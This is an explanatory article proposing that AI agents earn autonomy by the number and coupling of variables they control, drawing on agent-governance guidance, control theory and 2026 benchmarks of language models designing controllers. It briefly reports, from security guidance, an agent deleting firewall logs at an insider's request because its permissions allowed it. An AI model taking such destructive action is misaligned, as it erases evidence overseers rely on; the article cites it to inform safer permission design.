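# Granting AI agents autonomy by how many coupled variables they control

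## What does it mean to grant autonomy by what an agent controls?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, over several steps, to pursue a goal someone has given it. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests until a program works, and a purchasing agent compares suppliers and places orders. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do without asking a person first, and people usually allow more as agents succeed at harder tasks.

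Another possible rule is to grant autonomy according to what the agent can change. An agent that had shown it could set one variable well would be allowed to set two together, then more, with stronger evidence required where the variables affect one another. This is a proposal, and no standard or laboratory policy states it in that form. The evidence for and against it comes mostly from related fields: control engineering, experiments on language models, computer permissions, and the automation of aircraft and cars.

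### Agents, tools and permissions

Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. Most accounts include a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

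*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Judging by downloads, tools that act rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. An agent that can only read and analyse may still mislead someone, but a person would have to act on its output to cause damage.

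A permission lets an agent use a tool, read data or change something. It is technically enforced, unlike an instruction, which the agent may misread or ignore. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with five other security agencies, describes an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

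An agent's controlled variables are the things it can change through its permissions, such as a valve position, a spending limit, or the contents of a file. Counting permissions doesn't show how many variables an agent controls, because write access to one configuration file may cover fifty settings. In the extreme case, an agent with a computer and a browser as its tool can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore.

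### Autonomy and capability

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running all day in the background with nobody watching. It can do very little but has a great deal of autonomy. A far more capable agent may have to consult its user before every action. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately once they know what the agent can do.

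Companies have begun to write this separation into their procedures. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a review process for ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. The capability rating sets a ceiling on permission, and reviewers choose a level at or below it based on the potential impact, who is accountable and whether the action can be undone. On those grounds, they held one capable data-engineering agent below its ceiling. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that even a capable agent with valid permissions may lose its justification for acting. For example, if the evidence for a trading agent comes from calm markets, its authority should shrink when markets are disrupted, even though the agent hasn't changed.

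Others tie autonomy directly to capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can finish from start to end above a chosen success rate. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a task that needs a human check under a weak model may need none under a stronger one, because errors have become rare enough. Capability is a sensible requirement, since nobody should give an agent a job it cannot do. In practice, however, the autonomy users grant also depends on how familiar they are with the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concluded that users grant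 less autonomy than the models could handle, based partly on time-horizon measurements, which rate tasks by how long they take a person.

### Five levels that sort agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose the best-known scale of agent autonomy, which has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

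| Level | User's role | How the request plays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user steers by sending comments. |
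| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or an action that needs the user's consent. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer the same across the table to show that a developer can vary autonomy without changing anything else. We therefore cannot tell from the level alone what an agent controls. A level 4 agent, whose user approves the occasional consequential step, could adjust one thermostat or run the heating, ventilation and door locks of a hospital.

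Feng and colleagues treat access to tools, which they call agency, as a setting separate from autonomy. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool that can alter a database would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. IMDA likewise considers an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, alongside its autonomy, and in May 2026 it added system complexity to its list of risk factors. Both come close to the proposal, but they leave open how much more evidence an agent should need when it gains a second or a tenth thing to change, and whether it matters which things those are.

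### The proposal

The proposal is to grant an AI agent autonomy in stages, based on two measures of what it controls and not on task difficulty alone. The first measure, dimension of control, is the number of variables the agent can change independently in the same period. The second, coupling, is the degree to which the effect of changing one variable depends on, or spills over into, the others. An agent that gets good results setting each variable separately would earn the right to keep setting them separately. To earn joint control, the right to set them together, it would need good results from trials of joint control, and more of them as the number of variables or the coupling between them increases.

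How much autonomy to grant still depends on the task's difficulty and stakes. An agent that controls only one variable can cause a disaster if it is the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues, for example, contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can reverse, with an agent whose commands to a chemical process nobody can take back.

Granting agents autonomy in stages is already common advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations start with low-risk tasks, increase access and autonomy in phases, and roll both back after failures. They also warn that analysing each component separately is not enough, since many security risks come from how components interact. For software teams, *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of work, so that an agent might update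 routine dependencies on its own but need an approved plan before it changes the login system.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most exact rules for promotion. In each skill, an agent progresses from observing to producing drafts in isolation, then to producing drafts that a person approves, and finally to acting alone. To advance, its correction rate must be low and lower than it was three test periods earlier, and a human must authorise the step. Falling quality triggers automatic demotion. Because the rules assess each skill separately, an agent allowed to act alone in two skills may use both without being tested on the combination.

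### Two settings and one database

A small example shows what such a test would be for. A cloud agent manages a website by controlling two variables: the number of servers, now 10, and the number of database connections each server keeps open, now 40. More servers can handle more visitors, and more connections let each server handle more requests at once. The database refuses connections beyond a total of 520, and some visitors then get errors.

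| Servers | Connections per server | Total connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | Safe |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | Safe |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | Safe |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | Fails |

An engineer who tests either the move to 12 servers or the move to 50 connections on its own sees no problem, but the two changes together exceed the limit by 80.

The settings are coupled in two ways. First, both changes draw on the same initial room for 120 more connections. The extra servers take up 80 and the extra connections per server take up 100, so even if these effects simply added up, the total would be 580, which is over the limit. Second, the number of connections a new server adds depends on the other setting. Each of the two new servers now opens 50 connections instead of 40, which accounts for the last 20.

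The changes also don't have to happen at the same moment. If the agent adds the servers on Monday and raises the connections on Tuesday, the website fails on Tuesday, because the test that cleared 50 connections was based on 10 servers. Two variables count as belonging to the same period if a change to one is still in effect when the agent changes the other.

A competent agent could multiply 12 by 50, see that the total is too high, and stop. The example shows only that passing a separate test for each setting, and having sensible permissions for up to 12 servers and up to 50 connections, doesn't ensure that the two settings are safe together. A rule that capped the product at 520 would prevent the problem, but somebody would first have to notice that the settings share a limit.

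Now suppose that each server has its own small database that accepts 60 connections. Twelve servers at 40 connections each are safe, and so are ten servers at 50. With 12 servers at 50, each database receives 50 connections, as it did in the separate test. If nothing else ties the settings together, such as a common budget, the separate tests make a joint test unnecessary. The agent still controls two variables and would make the same two edits, but the coupling between the variables has changed because the servers have separate databases.

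### Three claims that need separate evidence

The proposal rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

The claim that more variables raise risk is true partly because more variables give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent mishandles each variable 1% of the time, independently, then with ten variables it will mishandle at least one about 9.6% of the time. Testing each variable alone is enough to predict that figure, so it gives no reason to require joint trials. The claim is interesting only if agents get worse at each variable as they have more of them to handle, which needs to be tested by experiment.

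The claim that coupling raises risk is about the system around the agent as well as the agent itself. The shared database produces a failure that neither separate test predicts. Coordination risk is the share of failures of this kind, and it needs a formula before anyone can measure it. Stein notes that some agent actions do harm only in combination, yet data on agents in use rarely show combinations. Anthropic rated nearly a million tool calls for risk, but had to judge each call in isolation because it could not link them into sessions. Rated this way, adding two servers and adding ten connections would both look harmless.

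Coupling can also be a reason to grant joint control. An agent that may change only the number of servers cannot go to 15, because 15 servers at 40 connections each need 600. An agent that controls both settings can safely go to 15 by cutting the connections to 34 per server, for a total of 510. Fewer variables are therefore not always safer, and the proposal can at most specify how much evidence should be required before an agent controls more of them.

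The proposal depends on the remaining claim, that the number of variables and their coupling add information that difficulty does not give. Hard tasks may be hard largely because they involve many things that affect one another, in which case a good measure of difficulty already reflects the danger and a second measure is unnecessary. However, the cloud agent makes the same two edits whether or not the servers share a database, which suggests that a measure of difficulty can miss the danger. A sceptic can answer that finding the shared limit is part of the job, and that a skilled person who looks for it takes longer. Settling the question would require comparing failure rates on equally difficult tasks that differ in how many variables the agent sets or how strongly those variables interact.

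## What does control theory say about controlling several variables at once?

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep quantities such as temperature, speed and liquid level at chosen values. Its basic unit is the feedback loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with a target, and a pump adjusts the inflow to reduce the difference. Engineers call the quantity the controller changes (here, the inflow) an input, and the quantity it tries to keep on target (the level) an output. An AI agent's "controlled variables" are inputs in this sense, although control textbooks often use that term for outputs.

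The gain from an input to an output is how much the output eventually changes per unit change in the input. If one more volt at the pump raises the level by 5 millimetres, the gain is 5 millimetres per volt. Many industrial controllers have integral action, which means they keep adjusting the input as long as any error remains. This removes lasting errors, but only if the gain has the sign the designer expected. If more pumping lowered the level, the controller would respond to a low level by pumping more, which would lower it further, until the pump reached its limit. A loop is stable if its output settles after a disturbance and unstable if the error keeps growing.

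### The gain matrix

When there are two inputs and two outputs, each input may affect both outputs. For small changes around normal operating conditions,

y₁ = g₁₁u₁ + g₁₂u₂

y₂ = g₂₁u₁ + g₂₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the inputs, and y₁ and y₂ are the resulting changes in the outputs. The four gains make up the gain matrix, G. The entry g₁₂, for example, is the effect of the second input on the first output. If g₁₂ and g₂₁ are both zero, the plant (the system being controlled) is really two separate plants.

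The size of g₁₂ and g₂₁ is a poor measure of coupling. As de Prada points out in lecture slides, the gains depend on the units. Measuring a flow in litres per hour instead of litres per second divides its gain by 3,600 without changing anything physical. The gains also don't directly show how one loop's behaviour changes when someone switches the other loop on.

### The relative gain

In *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, Bristol (1966) proposed measuring that change. Suppose one controller uses u₁ to control y₁ and another uses u₂ to control y₂. When the second loop is open, its controller is off and u₂ stays constant, so y₁ = g₁₁u₁ and the first loop's gain is g₁₁.

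Now close the second loop, and assume that its controller holds y₂ exactly on target. A change in u₁ would disturb y₂ by g₂₁u₁, so the second controller has to cancel the disturbance:

0 = g₂₁u₁ + g₂₂u₂, which gives u₂ = −(g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁

This correction also affects y₁. Putting it into the first equation gives

y₁ = (g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁

The relative gain is the first loop's gain with the other loop open, divided by its gain with the other loop closed:

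λ₁₁ = g₁₁ / (g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂) = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂))

The relative gain array lists this ratio, which has no units, for every pairing of an input with an output. Each row and column sums to 1, so for a two-by-two plant λ₁₁ determines the whole array. For larger plants, engineers compute the array by multiplying each entry of G by the matching entry of the transpose of its inverse.

| Relative gain | Effect on the first loop when the second loop closes |
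|---|---|
| Near 1 | Its gain hardly changes. |
| Between 0 and 1 | Its gain rises. At 0.5 it doubles. |
| Well above 1 | Its gain falls. At 10 it drops to a tenth. |
| Negative | Its gain changes sign. |

A common rule of thumb is to look for pairings with relative gains between 0.67 and 1.5. In the textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) treat values of about 5 to 10 or more as a sign that a plant is fundamentally difficult to control.

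A worked example in *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on industrial controllers, shows how one controller can reverse the sign of another loop's gain. The gains are g₁₁ = 1, g₁₂ = 2, g₂₁ = 1 and g₂₂ = 1, so the relative gain is −1. The second controller responds in proportion to its error, with an adjustable strength k, and the first loop's gain is then (1 − k)/(1 + k). That is 1 when the second controller is off, 0.11 when k is 0.8, and −0.23 when k is 1.6. Once k exceeds 1, the first controller pushes its output the wrong way, even though its own settings haven't changed. If the controllers swap inputs, the corresponding gain is (2 + k)/(1 + k), which is positive for every k.

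Bristol proved few of the claims in the 1966 paper, and the array remained a rule of thumb for years. Grosdidier, Morari and Holt gave it a firmer basis in 1985. The purpose of such a measure, as Grosdidier (1986) put it in a thesis the following year, is to indicate when the stability of the separate loops guarantees the stability of the whole. Skogestad and Postlethwaite reproduce the key theorem. Take a stable plant whose controllers all have integral action, and suppose that one loop has a negative steady-state relative gain. Then at least one of these things is true:

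- The complete system is unstable.
- That loop is unstable on its own.
- The rest of the system is unstable when that loop is off.

With only two loops, an engineer who tests each loop with the other one off, and finds both stable, has ruled out the last two possibilities. The complete system must therefore be unstable.

### Two pumps and four tanks

The coupling is easy to see in a laboratory plant built at Lund Institute of Technology in 1996. *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999) describes the plant's four tanks, with tank 3 above tank 1 and tank 4 above tank 2. Pump 1 sends a fraction γ₁ of its water straight to tank 1 and the rest to tank 4, which drains into tank 2. Pump 2 sends a fraction γ₂ straight to tank 2 and the rest to tank 3, which drains into tank 1. The task is to control the levels in the two lower tanks.

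The level in tank 1 follows from a balance of flows:

A₁ dh₁/dt = γ₁k₁v₁ + a₃√(2gh₃) − a₁√(2gh₁)

The left side is the rate at which tank 1 gains water, where A₁ is the tank's area and h₁ its level. The terms on the right are the flow from pump 1 at voltage v₁, the flow draining from tank 3, and the flow out through tank 1's outlet. The constants a₁ and a₃ are the outlet areas of tanks 1 and 3, k₁ converts voltage into flow, and g is gravity. The other tanks have similar equations.

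Once the levels settle, tank 1 receives γ₁ of pump 1's flow and 1 − γ₂ of pump 2's, while tank 2 receives 1 − γ₁ and γ₂. Putting these shares into the formula for the relative gain gives

λ₁₁ = γ₁γ₂ / (γ₁ + γ₂ − 1)

The relative gain depends only on the valve settings. With the same two pumps and four tanks, it is about 1.2 when both valves send 70% of the water straight down, 13 when they send 51%, and −0.2 when they send 30%.

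In experiments, Johansson and colleagues found that a simple controller in each loop was sufficient when most of the water went directly to the lower tanks. When most of it went through the upper tanks, the achievable response was almost ten times slower. Some students thought their design had failed and stopped the experiment to look for the fault. Johansson and colleagues also cite a separate study in which controllers that handled both pumps together had no advantage over single-loop controllers in the easy setting but gave better responses in the hard one.

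Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, used a simulated version of the plant to compare ways of tuning controllers. They changed each pump's voltage slightly and measured the effect on both levels, in metres per volt:

| | Pump 1 | Pump 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level in tank 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Level in tank 2 | 0.029 | 0.008 |

Each pump mainly affects the tank on the opposite side. If pump 1 controls tank 1 and pump 2 controls tank 2, the relative gain is

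λ₁₁ = 1 / (1 − (0.024 × 0.029)/(0.005 × 0.008)) = 1 / (1 − 17.4) ≈ −0.06

The sign is negative because a second controller reverses pump 1's effect on tank 1. With pump 2 constant, one more volt at pump 1 raises tank 1 by 5 millimetres and tank 2 by 29 millimetres. To bring tank 2 back down, the second controller would have to cut pump 2 by about 3.6 volts, which lowers tank 1 by 87 millimetres. Tank 1 therefore falls by 82 millimetres overall, and a controller tuned while pump 2 was constant would adjust pump 1 in the wrong direction. By the theorem above, two integral controllers that are each stable alone with these pairings will be unstable together.

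Shu and colleagues also tested an automatic method that tunes each loop separately. Their score added the tracking error to a penalty for moving the pumps, so lower was better. Separate tuning scored 28.6, worse than the 22.7 for leaving the pumps alone, and a language model given no information about the coupling did no better. Shu and colleagues attribute these results to the negative relative gain, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their controllers already used the crossed pairings, with pump 1 controlling tank 2 and pump 2 controlling tank 1. The relative gain for those pairings is 1.06, which looks nearly ideal.

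The breakdown of the score suggests another cause. Separate tuning slightly reduced the tracking error, from 22.7 to 21.7, but the penalty for pump movement outweighed the improvement. The targets required one level to rise while the other fell, and each pump feeds both tanks, so the two controllers worked against each other. A search that adjusted both controllers together lowered the score to about 11.9. Shu and colleagues describe the coordinated solution as one strong loop and one weak one, which testing either loop alone would not reveal. Separate tuning can therefore fail even where the steady-state relative gain looks good.

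### A distillation column and the condition number

Coupling can also make joint control difficult. Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, studied a model of a distillation column, a tower that separates a mixture into a light and a heavy component by boiling it. The top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. The controller can change the reflux, which is the condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, which is the vapour rising from the bottom. With the outputs in percentage points of light component, the gains are as follows:

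| | Reflux | Boilup |
|---|---|---|
| Top product | 87.8 | −86.4 |
| Bottom product | 108.2 | −109.6 |

The relative gain is about 35, which means that closing the second loop cuts the first loop's gain to about 1/35 of its former value. This happens because the two inputs have nearly equal and opposite effects.

Raising the reflux by one unit while lowering the boilup by one unit changes the two products by 174.2 and 217.8. Raising both by one unit changes them by only 1.4 and −1.4. The condition number, which is the plant's largest gain divided by its smallest over all combinations of inputs, measures this unevenness. The size of a combined change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual changes. This column's condition number is 141.7.

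*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) gives a physical reason for this. Changing the inputs in opposite directions alters how much material leaves at each end of the column. The flow from the top has to match the amount of light component in the feed, so a small mismatch spoils the purity. Increasing both inputs together only makes more material circulate inside the column, which makes both products slightly purer.

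A joint controller can calculate the inputs it needs from the gain matrix. To raise the top composition by one point and leave the bottom alone, it increases the reflux by 0.399 and the boilup by 0.394. If the equipment delivers 20% too much of the reflux change and 20% too little of the boilup change, the actual increases are 0.479 and 0.315. In the linear model, the compositions then move by 14.8 and 17.3 points instead of 1 and 0. Feedback corrects part of the error, but in simulations by Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, both compositions still reached about six times the requested change before they settled.

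Separate controllers for the two loops avoid this sensitivity. *The Use of RGA and Condition Number as Robustness Measures* (Skogestad and Havre, 1996) compares how much each design amplifies disturbances at its worst frequency with 20% input errors. The joint controller amplified them by a factor of about 14, compared with 1.05 for the separate controllers. However, the separate controllers were extremely slow to change one product without the other. Giving one controller both inputs and an accurate model therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, and can make the consequences of small errors worse.

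Choosing different inputs helps. If the controller changes the flow of top product and the boilup, the same column still has two inputs, but its relative gain is 0.45 and its condition number is 71. A joint controller then performs well despite the same 20% errors, because an error in the boilup no longer upsets the balance of material leaving the column. Similarly, the designers of an AI agent partly determine how much coupling it faces when they choose which settings it can change.

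A large condition number does not imply that a plant's variables are coupled. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of a plant with gains of 100 and 1 and no cross-effects. Its condition number is 100, but its relative gain is 1, and changing the units would bring the condition number down to 1. Large relative gains, however, always come with a large condition number.

### The number of loops and the coupling between them

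The *Interaction* chapter notes that industrial control systems may have thousands of loops and that engineers can often treat them one at a time, because the interaction between them is negligible. If a thousand uncoupled loops are each easy to control alone, they are also easy to control together. More loops mean more chances for something to break, but running them together adds no new way to fail. Two coupled loops on the distillation column or the four-tank plant can be much harder to control than all thousand.

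Even the difficulty of controlling each loop alone doesn't determine how hard it is to control both together. The same chapter describes a plant in which either loop can respond as fast as the engineer likes while the other is off. The relative gain is 3, and with both loops on, the system becomes unstable if the engineer triples the strength of the controllers. In another of the chapter's examples, each loop is severely limited alone, but the two together respond very quickly because their interaction removes the limitation. If either loop then breaks, the system becomes unstable.

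The number of inputs matters most when nobody can rule out coupling. To check whether a system stays stable as loops go in and out of service, an engineer has to consider every combination of loops, which means 3 combinations for two loops and 1,023 for ten. Going from two loops to ten also raises the number of ways to pair inputs with outputs from 2 to more than 3.6 million. Planning ahead takes more computation too. *Quantifying the potential benefits of constrained control for a large scale system* gives the example of a controller that plans 50 inputs over 10 steps and has to solve a problem with 500 variables and at least 1,000 constraints each time it acts.

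Shu and colleagues saw a similar rise in the effort needed for tuning. A global search needed about 360 trial runs to tune the two loops of the four-tank plant reliably and about 2,400 to tune a plant with three loops. The plants also differed in other ways, so the extra loop may not account for the whole increase.

Engineers reduce coupling partly by making some loops respond faster than others. If one loop responds at least five times faster than another, it has largely settled before the slower one moves, and neither is disturbed much by the other's adjustments. This allows what Skogestad and Postlethwaite call sequential design, in which the engineer tunes the fastest loop, leaves it running, and then tunes the next one. The process resembles staged trust, since each step adds only one controller, which is tested with the earlier ones running. The drawback is that later loops may depend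 on earlier ones, so if an earlier controller fails or its input reaches a limit, the rest of the system can become unstable.

Good joint performance can hide this kind of dependence. Skogestad and Postlethwaite imagine their own offices, one in Britain and one in Norway, with each heater responding to the temperature in the other office. The arrangement is absurd because the rooms are uncoupled, but with careful tuning it works to some extent. The feedback loop runs through both rooms and both controllers, so if either controller stops, neither room has working temperature control. Temperatures measured while both controllers are running might not reveal this problem.

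### One input can steer many states

Counting inputs also understates how much a controller can affect. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next. For the four-tank plant, these are the four water levels. A linear system is controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Process engineers also use "controllability" more loosely to mean how well any controller could perform on a plant.

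Suppose that one pump feeds two tanks equally, and that the second tank drains twice as fast as the first. With suitable units, and with x₁ and x₂ as the differences from the normal levels,

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + u

The standard test uses these equations in the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu. A system with n state variables is controllable if the vectors B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B span all n dimensions. Here B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −2). Neither is a multiple of the other, so in the linear model one pump can bring the two levels to any chosen pair of values. This is possible because the tanks drain at different rates. For example, a burst of pumping followed by a pause leaves more water in the slower-draining tank. If the tanks drained at the same rate, AB would be (−1, −1), and the pump could not affect the difference between the levels.

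The test, applied to the equations of the four-tank plant, shows that its two pumps can steer all four levels at nearly every valve setting, for small changes around normal operation. The pumps can't hold all four levels at arbitrary values, because each pair of constant pump speeds leads to one fixed set of levels. In general, a controller can hold no more outputs at independent targets than it has inputs. The test also doesn't measure effort, so a controllable system may still need enormous inputs or a very precise sequence of them.

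An agent's dimension of control counts inputs, so it has the same weakness. An agent that can change only the number of servers behind a website can, over an afternoon, affect the bill, the response times and the load on the database. It can't set them independently, but it can put the system into many different conditions. Capping the number of variables would not reduce that range of conditions, but limiting how far or how often the agent may change the number of servers would.

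### Where the relative gain array misleads

The relative gain array misses coupling that runs in only one direction, though a related table, the performance relative gain array, detects it. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give an example with g₁₁ = 1, g₁₂ = 0, g₂₁ = 5 and g₂₂ = 1. The product g₁₂g₂₁ is zero, so the relative gain is exactly 1, but the first input has a large effect on the second output. When both loops are equally fast, varying the target for the first output can disturb the second output by about two and a half times as much. The engineer has to make the first loop about five times slower to keep the disturbance acceptable. One-way coupling can't make stable loops unstable, but it can still cause large disturbances. It is also common in software, where a change to a shared library affects the programs that use it, but changes to those programs don't affect the library.

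With four or more loops, the array can also miss instability. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a four-input plant in which every chosen pairing has a relative gain of 1 and each loop is stable alone, yet all four together are unstable. They admit that they were wrong in their book's first edition to take an array of this kind to mean that coupling could run in only one direction. The array misses the instability because it compares only two extremes, with all the other loops either off or working perfectly. A direct calculation shows that this plant's second and third loops are unstable when they run together without the others, so testing the loops in pairs would have revealed the problem.

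The coupling between variables can also depend on how fast they change. Skogestad and Postlethwaite analyse a pressurised vessel that separates oil from gas, where the controller adjusts a liquid valve and a vapour valve. The relative gain for the obvious pairing is 1 for very slow and very fast changes, but about 0.25 in between. A controller working at those intermediate speeds would do better with the pairings reversed. An engineer who measured only the steady-state gains would conclude that there was no two-way coupling.

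The array also describes a plant only near the conditions where its gains were measured. *A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013) notes that Bristol's definition assumed a linearised process that doesn't change over time. Smooth curvature is often manageable. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988), a more realistic study of the distillation column, greatly reduced its effect by using the logarithms of the compositions. Sudden limits are harder to deal with. In the earlier example of a website whose database refuses connections beyond 520, small changes around 10 servers and 40 connections per server cause no errors. Every measured gain from the settings to the error rate is therefore zero, which leaves the relative gain undefined and gives no sign of the limit.

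Many of the variables an agent controls, such as the contents of a file, have no gain, so software needs other measures of coupling. The controllers in these examples also follow fixed rules and can't detect when they are counteracting each other. A language-model agent might notice that its corrections were making things worse, or read about a shared limit before changing anything. We would need experiments on agents to learn how often they do either.

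## Do AI models do worse as they control more variables?

If AI models get worse at each variable as they control more of them, their success rate should fall faster than the extra chances for mistakes alone would explain. Several experiments from 2026 allow that comparison, but most test language models that design controllers or follow lists of instructions, and few test agents at work.

### One to six variables

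The most direct test is CoDyControlBench, from *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Six models had to design controllers for 132 simulated systems, such as weights joined by springs. Each system has one to six degrees of freedom, which are the coordinates needed to describe its position. Each coordinate has its own input, so the number of degrees of freedom is also the number of inputs to control. There are 12 systems with one degree of freedom and 24 of each larger size. The coordinates are coupled in half of the larger systems and independent in the rest. The systems also differ in how quickly their oscillations die away and in whether their equations are linear or change over time.

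The models had to write two kinds of controller for each system. A PID controller reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, so the main job is to choose good settings. A sliding-mode controller uses the system's equations to push the system onto a chosen path towards the target. The models received the equations and a code template, and had three rounds to improve each design, with simulation results or error messages after each. A design passed if every coordinate stayed within 2% of its target for the last second of a five-second simulation and none overshot by more than 100%. Zhou and colleagues ran the whole test three times.

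On average, the six models succeeded about 92% of the time with one or two variables and 56% with six. The gap between the best and worst variable counts was 36.3 percentage points, about twice the 17.6-point gap between the two types of controller.

Part of this fall comes from the pass rule, which fails a design if any one coordinate fails. GLM-5.2 passed 95.8% of the one-variable tasks. If it handled each of six coordinates as well as it handled one, and its failures were independent, it would pass 0.958⁶, or about 77%, of the six-variable tasks. It passed 70.1%, so the pass rule alone can account for about 70% of its fall. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other models.

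| Success rate (%) by number of variables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Predicted for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 79.9 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 73.6 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.3 | 91.0 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 54 |
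| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.6 | 77.1 | 61.8 | 29.9 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 16 |

Five of the six models did worse than predicted, and Qwen did better.

The predictions of 100% for GPT and Gemini are uncertain because each rests on only 72 one-variable trials. A model with a true success rate of 96% would pass all 72 trials about one time in twenty, but it would pass only 78% of six-variable tasks. However, both models also passed all 144 of their two-variable trials, which makes 360 coordinates without a failure for each model. This suggests a success rate above 99% per coordinate and a prediction of at least 95% for six variables. Both models scored below that. The trials repeat the same tasks three times, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials would, and GPT's shortfall is less certain than Gemini's.

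The predictions are also probably too low, which makes the shortfalls more striking. The calculation applies one average success rate to tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that Claude passed every one-variable sliding-mode task and 80.6% of the one-variable PID tasks, for an average of 90.3%. The prediction for six variables would then be the average of 100% and 27%, or 64%, instead of 54%. The prediction will also be too low if a model uses similar settings for every coordinate, because the coordinates will then tend to pass or fail together. That may be why Qwen did better than predicted.

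### Why the models got worse at each variable

Gemini's results on independent systems are the clearest evidence that adding variables makes a task harder even when the variables aren't coupled. A task with six variables that don't affect one another amounts to six separate one-variable tasks. Gemini passed every one-variable task but only 80.6% of the tasks with six independent variables. Unless the individual variables in the larger systems were harder to control, handling six at once made Gemini worse at each.

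The limit on rounds may have contributed to the decline. A model had three rounds whether it was tuning one coordinate or six, so it had fewer attempts per coordinate in larger systems. Zhou and colleagues retested DeepSeek on PID controllers with ten rounds and a looser tolerance of 5%. It then passed 66.7% of the six-variable tasks, compared with 29.2% in the main test, but results varied widely between runs. It passed all the one-variable tasks, so its pass rate still fell considerably with more variables.

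The decline is also uneven. With three variables, Claude succeeded 73.6% of the time, exactly the rate predicted by cubing its one-variable success rate. With four, its success rate dropped to 38.2%, when the same method predicted 66%, and it hardly changed as more variables were added. A trial with only two or three variables would not have revealed that drop.

Training can remove the decline. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 599 controller-tuning sessions that included written reasoning from GPT-5.5. Under the same easier rules as the DeepSeek retest, it passed 69.4% of the one-variable tasks and the same share of the six-variable tasks, with no downward trend in between. If the model had an independent 69.4% chance of getting each variable right, it would have passed only 11% of the six-variable tasks. A second copy, trained on the same sessions without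 the reasoning, passed 50.0% of the one-variable tasks and 2.8% of the six-variable tasks.

This comparison supports the case for joint trials better than the overall decline does. DeepSeek scored 100% on one-variable tasks and the small model scored 69.4%, but they were about equal on six-variable tasks. Someone who had tested them only on one-variable tasks would have wrongly expected a large difference on six-variable ones.

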